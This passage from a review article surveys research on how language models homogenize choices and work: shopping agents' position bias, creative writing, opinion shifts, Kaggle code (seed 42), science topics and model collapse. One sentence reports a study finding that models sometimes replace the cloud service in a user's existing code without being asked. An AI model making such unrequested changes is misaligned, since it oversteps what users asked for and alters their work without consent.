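Agents can also complete the purchase. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people could buy products inside ChatGPT, as Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) note in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock online shop to see what agents would buy. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then fitted the formula

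P(agent picks product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where U is a product's total score for its position, price, rating and other features. The table uses their estimates to show what each agent would do if all eight products were identical. An agent with no position bias would pick each slot 12.5% of the time and the bottom row half the time.

| Agent's model | Top row, 1st slot | Top row, 2nd slot | Top row, 3rd slot | Top row, 4th slot | Whole bottom row |
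|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on which part of it. The biases persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini. A shop that awards one badge could send many customers' agents to the same product.

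When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products, although the products had not changed. All three companies have since released newer models, which may favour other slots.

List order matters less when agents have better information, but it still matters. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 32 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. A better place in the list was worth about $12 a night.

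### Quality, fame or accident

A model's default answer may reflect the answer's quality, its popularity in the training text, or an accident of training or layout. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one thing and asking again, because each would lead to a different result.

| Default | What the evidence suggests | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | Popularity, since people use the image too | Collecting people's metaphors under supervision, without AI |
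| The same five drill brands | Quality or fame, since three companies' models agree | Blind trials of the drills, and swapping the brand names on their descriptions |
| Fitbit Inspire, which Claude Sonnet 4 picked 45% of the time and the other two agents about 25% | Partly accident, since the models disagree about the same eight watches | Training the same model again with different random settings |
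| A slot on the page | Accident, since a slot contains no information about the product | Shuffling the products, which Allouah and colleagues did |

Swapping the brand names on the drills' descriptions would separate the effect of fame from that of quality. If the models still chose DeWalt when its name was on a different drill's description, they would be choosing by reputation. Malthouse and colleagues found that a brand's prominence in the lists was only loosely related to its salience among consumers. Google searches for the brand predicted its prominence better, with a correlation of 0.63. Searches could reflect how much people write about a brand, how good it is, or both.

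Counting mentions in the training text may not be enough to test for popularity. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone could not predict which comparisons a model would favour. Agreement between different companies' models is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

To check whether the five drill brands won arbitrarily, a researcher would also need to record what shoppers choose from a full range without a chatbot or bestseller list.

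### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to make the model's choice of words more random. Raising a setting called temperature does this by giving unlikely words a better chance. Wu and colleagues found that this made reviews only slightly more varied before they stopped making sense. At the highest setting they report for Llama 2 chat, about half of the reviews failed a coherence test. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which excludes more of the unlikely words when the model is more confident. It removed some near-duplicates, but 61% of pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8.

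Jiang and colleagues therefore consider changes to training a crucial part of the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p sampling was a poor test, because the human ratings its own inventors collected show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

Rewording the request appears to work better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings with 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But about twice as many answers could not be classified, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the gain may come from unusual phrasing.

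Peter and colleagues found that asking models to brainstorm very different climate solutions before answering made them default to renewable energy less often, but alternative economic systems still almost never appeared in their answers. ClimateGPT, a model tuned for climate questions, kept more of the variety in the base models' answers.

Shoppers can get past a model's default recommendations by describing what they need. When Malthouse and colleagues described the shopper as a weekend hobbyist or a teacher on field trips, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used language from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models had information about both brands, but a shopper would already have to know a brand's marketing language to get the same result.

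Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore list position, but the position bias remained. Telling them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to it. A shop could shuffle its products for every visiting agent so that each seller gets the favoured slot equally often, but each shopper would still receive a product partly because of its position. An agent could reduce that risk by viewing several shuffled versions of the same page and buying the product it picked most often.

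## Studies of people who use the same models

A language model may give thousands of people nearly the same answer, but they can ignore it, edit it or ask again. Researchers therefore have to compare people's finished work to learn whether it becomes more alike. They also have to judge the quality of each piece separately from the variety of the whole set. If ten students hand in well-written essays that all make the same argument, each essay may deserve a higher mark than before, but the ten essays together contain fewer ideas.

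### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly split the writers into three groups. One group had no AI, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the last could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, before learning that some writers had used AI.

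| Compared with writers who had no AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Rated usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Usefulness here means how well a story suits its readers and how likely a publisher would be to turn it into a book. AI ideas raised similarity only slightly, by roughly a tenth of the range of about eight points among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser counted every writer who could request an idea, including the 12% who declined, so writers' decisions about using AI cannot explain the differences.

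The writers seem to have stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than stories written without AI were. The stories were about as alike whether writers had access to five ideas or one.

Weaker writers gained the most from AI ideas. Before the task, Doshi and Hauser had everyone list ten words as different from one another as possible, a standard test of creativity. Access to up to five AI ideas raised the novelty and usefulness of low scorers' stories by about 11% each, to the level of high scorers' stories, which barely improved. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but the stories as a group become less varied.

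If the convergence comes from drawing on one source, more varied sources should reduce it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this with 97 stories and nearly the same design. Writers received plots at random from a pool of 300 that an AI had written as ten personas. The researchers conclude that varied personas can reduce the convergence, though each group had only about 32 writers.

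Pooled results from other experiments also show the loss of variety that Doshi and Hauser found. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people who work with generative AI produce a less diverse set of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The AI ideas were more similar to one another than the human ideas were, by an average of 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the gap varied greatly between datasets.

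### After the AI is taken away

If people's work becomes more similar only because they copy text from the same model, the similarity should end when they stop using it. The similarity could last if the model changes how they look for ideas.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested 61 university students over a week and again on day 30. Each day the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and then worked on a product-design problem. The study randomly assigned 31 students to use ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6, while the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on days 1, 7 and 30. The table shows how similar the listed uses were within each group, where 1 means identical.

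| Day | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they had it, but the improvement was mostly gone on day 7. Their ideas were still more alike than the other group's on day 30. The evidence for this lasting effect is thin because it comes from one short task and 61 people. The gap was also wider on day 30 than on day 7, which is odd for an after-effect. The two groups were practically the same on day 7 on another measure, the spread of their ideas on a two-dimensional map. Liu and colleagues describe the later ideas as AI-like, but they measured only how similar the students' ideas were to one another, not to ChatGPT's.

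A larger experiment suggests that the kind of help matters. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues gave 460 people a similar task with objects such as a shoe or a tyre. In three rounds, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, others saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and did a final round without help.

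In that final round, people who had seen strategies had less original ideas than people who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike across the group. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the unassisted group in originality or in the variety of each person's own list. They had submitted about five ideas per round after seeing seven, and theirs were less original on average than the ones they saw, which suggests they may have mostly ignored the AI. A method for finding ideas may therefore carry over to the next task more easily than a list of answers.

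Kumar and colleagues' final round came only minutes after the assisted ones, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. It is also puzzling that, while the strategies were on the screen, they made no significant difference to variety across people.

### Style and opinion

A shared model can also pull people towards one culture's way of writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote about their cultural practices and values. Some participants, chosen at random, received AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns. The Americans also saved more effort than the Indians did, probably because the suggestions fitted what they already wanted to write.

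Research papers have also lost some signs of their authors' backgrounds. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in paper abstracts after language models arrived. The traces weakened much more when the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract. They treat that drop as an upper limit, since real authors use AI selectively and in different ways.

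Whether AI also changes people's opinions is harder to establish. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those had it write a large part of the text. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among these heavy users. But participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm view may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

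Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a similar direction, whichever company had built them.

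A model asked to correct only the grammar could still change the meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The students could not reject edits in this test, as writers normally can, so the results show what the models suggest more than what people accept.

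### What Kaggle programmers kept and what they delegated

Two essays can use similar phrases to argue opposite cases, so more similar wording does not prove that ideas have converged. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separates wording from ideas by studying computer code from Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. He analysed 61,565 public submissions that 28,926 people made to 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

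His simplest example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that a program makes the same "random" choices every time it runs. Most programmers don't care which number they use. Many choose 42 because it is the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among Kaggle submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

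The share was already rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and that trend would have taken it to about 56%. Burtch's estimates imply that it rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. To link this to AI use, he trained software to recognise AI-written comments in code. He then compared submissions by the same person, allowing for differences between competitions. Code whose comments looked fully AI-written was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than code whose comments looked fully human.

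Burtch then measured how similar the submissions to each competition were, after masking the seeds and removing the comments. One measure compares the words in the code and gives more weight to rare ones. The other uses a model trained to find programs that do similar things. To check that the measures capture different features, he wrote 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables.

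| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The average distance in wording on Kaggle started to fall after ChatGPT's release, by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, or about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a level of 0.78. The distance in approach did not change significantly.

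Burtch also examined which parts of the code had converged. The table shows how fast the distance between submissions changed after ChatGPT's release.

| Part of the code | Change in distance per month |
|---|---|
| Names of libraries | −0.0031 |
| Names of variables | −0.0030 |
| Calls to functions | −0.0026 |
| Names of options | −0.0024 |
| Numerical settings | No clear change |
| Text settings | No clear change |

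The convergence in function calls came from routine work such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, which largely determine how a program solves the problem, stayed as varied as before.

Burtch suggests that contestants tell the AI which algorithm to use but leave the seed and the data loading to it. That would explain why algorithms stayed varied while seeds and data loading converged on the model's defaults, but he did not see anyone's prompts. Contestants also had a strong reason to try different algorithms, because competitions reward whoever beats the rest. Burtch expects approaches to converge more where programmers want a working program and don't mind how it works.

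The evidence that wording converged is stronger than the evidence that approaches did not. The 95% confidence interval for the change in approach runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so it includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Approaches were also somewhat more alike in competitions with more AI-written comments, although the link was about half as strong as for wording. But a separate measure of how many independent ways the submissions differed fell clearly for wording and stayed flat for approach.

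New contestants who rely heavily on AI could make submissions more alike on average, even if everyone else worked as before. So Burtch repeated the analysis with people who had competed before ChatGPT, comparing each person's later work with their earlier work. Their wording also became more alike, but their approaches did not. Because Kaggle users can see and reuse one another's code, he also excluded submissions that openly copied another contestant's. Habits that people pick up by reading public code could still spread without an AI model, which may be how 42 first became popular.

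Similar code may make programmers fail together. During a Kaggle competition, contestants see their scores on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the result. Across 129 competitions, Burtch found that severe drops from the visible score to the hidden one were about twice as common where submissions were most alike. Burtch can't attribute this to AI, since submissions are more alike in some competitions than in others mainly because the tasks differ.

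### Libraries and cloud services

A library is ready-made code that programmers can use in their own projects. If coding assistants keep suggesting the same few libraries, better new ones would struggle to find users.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models systematically favour certain libraries and languages. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes two related results. Gu and colleagues argue that models tend to use popular libraries and overlook lesser-known ones that do the same job. Zhang and colleagues found that models favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace the service in a user's existing code without being asked.

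Burtch's result on library names suggests that such preferences reach finished work, because no other part of the code converged faster. It does not show which libraries gained, or whether the leading ones now have a larger share of all projects. Contestants' library choices within a competition could also become more similar because more contestants use the same long list of standard tools. A researcher could test this by counting the libraries in new public projects each month and checking whether those that models recommend gain users faster than equivalent ones that models rarely mention.

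### Public writing and the topics of science

Studies of public text point to the same split between form and content. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), that the main content stayed the same while the style became simpler and more uniform. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) adds that Reddit posts written with AI carry fewer of the stylistic signs that used to reveal a writer's personality or background. Comparing all writing from before and after 2022 avoids the problem that people who choose to adopt AI may differ from those who don't, but anything else that changed over those years could also have affected the writing.

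The best-known study of scientific topics is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers identified 310,957 papers that used AI, mostly methods much older than chatbots, such as programs that classify images. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

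Hao and colleagues then placed each paper on a map of about 770 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI and measured the area each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. Citations were also distributed less evenly among the AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for other papers.

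The paper's comparison of two samples does not establish the claim in its abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and adding them to the rest cannot reduce the range of topics that all papers cover. Science as a whole narrows only if scientists who adopt AI abandon other topics, which the comparison can't show.

Scientists who adopt AI also differ from those who don't. To account for this, Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early records, and found that those who adopted AI still had more papers and citations. They also found that where scientists used AI had almost no connection to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, and depended much more on how much data was available. AI papers may therefore cluster because the methods need large datasets, which only some subjects have. They acknowledge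 that they cannot fully establish cause.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found the same pattern with a simpler count. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. Papers that reported other methods were no more concentrated by topic than papers that reported no method, so having a method does not by itself explain the gap. The result does not show whether AI narrowed anyone's choice of topic.

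Studies of the years since chatbots became widely used do not show a general narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of whole fields before and after 2022. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell steadily in computer science, a decline the researchers attribute to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. In health and life sciences, variety seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of the drop came from standard phrases. When the researchers removed 105 of these phrases, the trend moved closer to the flat trends in physics and mathematics.

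*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that individual scientists worked across a wider range of fields after language models spread. The researchers matched scientists whose writing showed heavy AI use with similar scientists whose writing showed little. The heavy users had already worked more broadly before 2022, and the gap then grew, so AI use does not explain the whole difference. Science as a whole could still become less varied while each scientist works more broadly, as in the simulations where each shopper bought more kinds of product while the market became more concentrated.

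*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) provides some evidence against homogenization in a study of artists who used programs that turn text into images. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open program that anyone can modify, artists who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. After the release of Midjourney, a closed program, a small group of artists contributed most of the new ideas. The artists chose whether to use AI, so adventurous ones may have adopted it first.

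### When users' work becomes training data

Language models could enter a feedback loop like that of recommender systems if developers train new models on work that contains older models' defaults. Parts of this loop are already visible. Burtch's software detected AI-written comments in about 17% of Kaggle submissions by mid-2026, up from about 1%. In a broad sample of machine-learning code on GitHub, more than 70% of files that set a seed used 42 by early 2026. Developers commonly train models on such public code.

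In the best-known study of such a loop, published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained several successive models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the models wrote nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose 2 of 100 human-written texts mention an unusual idea, and a model learns this rate exactly. If the model writes 100 new texts, there is a 13% chance that none of them mentions the idea. If that happens and the next model learns only from the new texts, the idea is lost permanently. If the developer adds the new texts to the original 100 instead, later models can still learn the idea from the two human-written texts that mention it.

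Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original human data. Developers usually keep their older data, so Shumailov and colleagues' experiment describes an extreme case. But Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe showed that even a small fixed share of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

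A model can also keep working well while its defaults spread. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, retraining removed an accidental default only because writers partly kept to their own style. Few programmers have a preferred random seed to counteract the model's default, so if they accept whatever it writes, their code adds that default to the training data. This feedback loop should therefore be strongest for the choices that people leave to the model. Training on recent human work would also be a poor remedy, since much of it already contains the defaults.

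A developer could test this directly by training the same model twice, once on public code from before ChatGPT and once on recent public code. If models' output is feeding back into their training data, the model trained on recent code should write 42 more often. The comparison would also show which libraries it uses more often.
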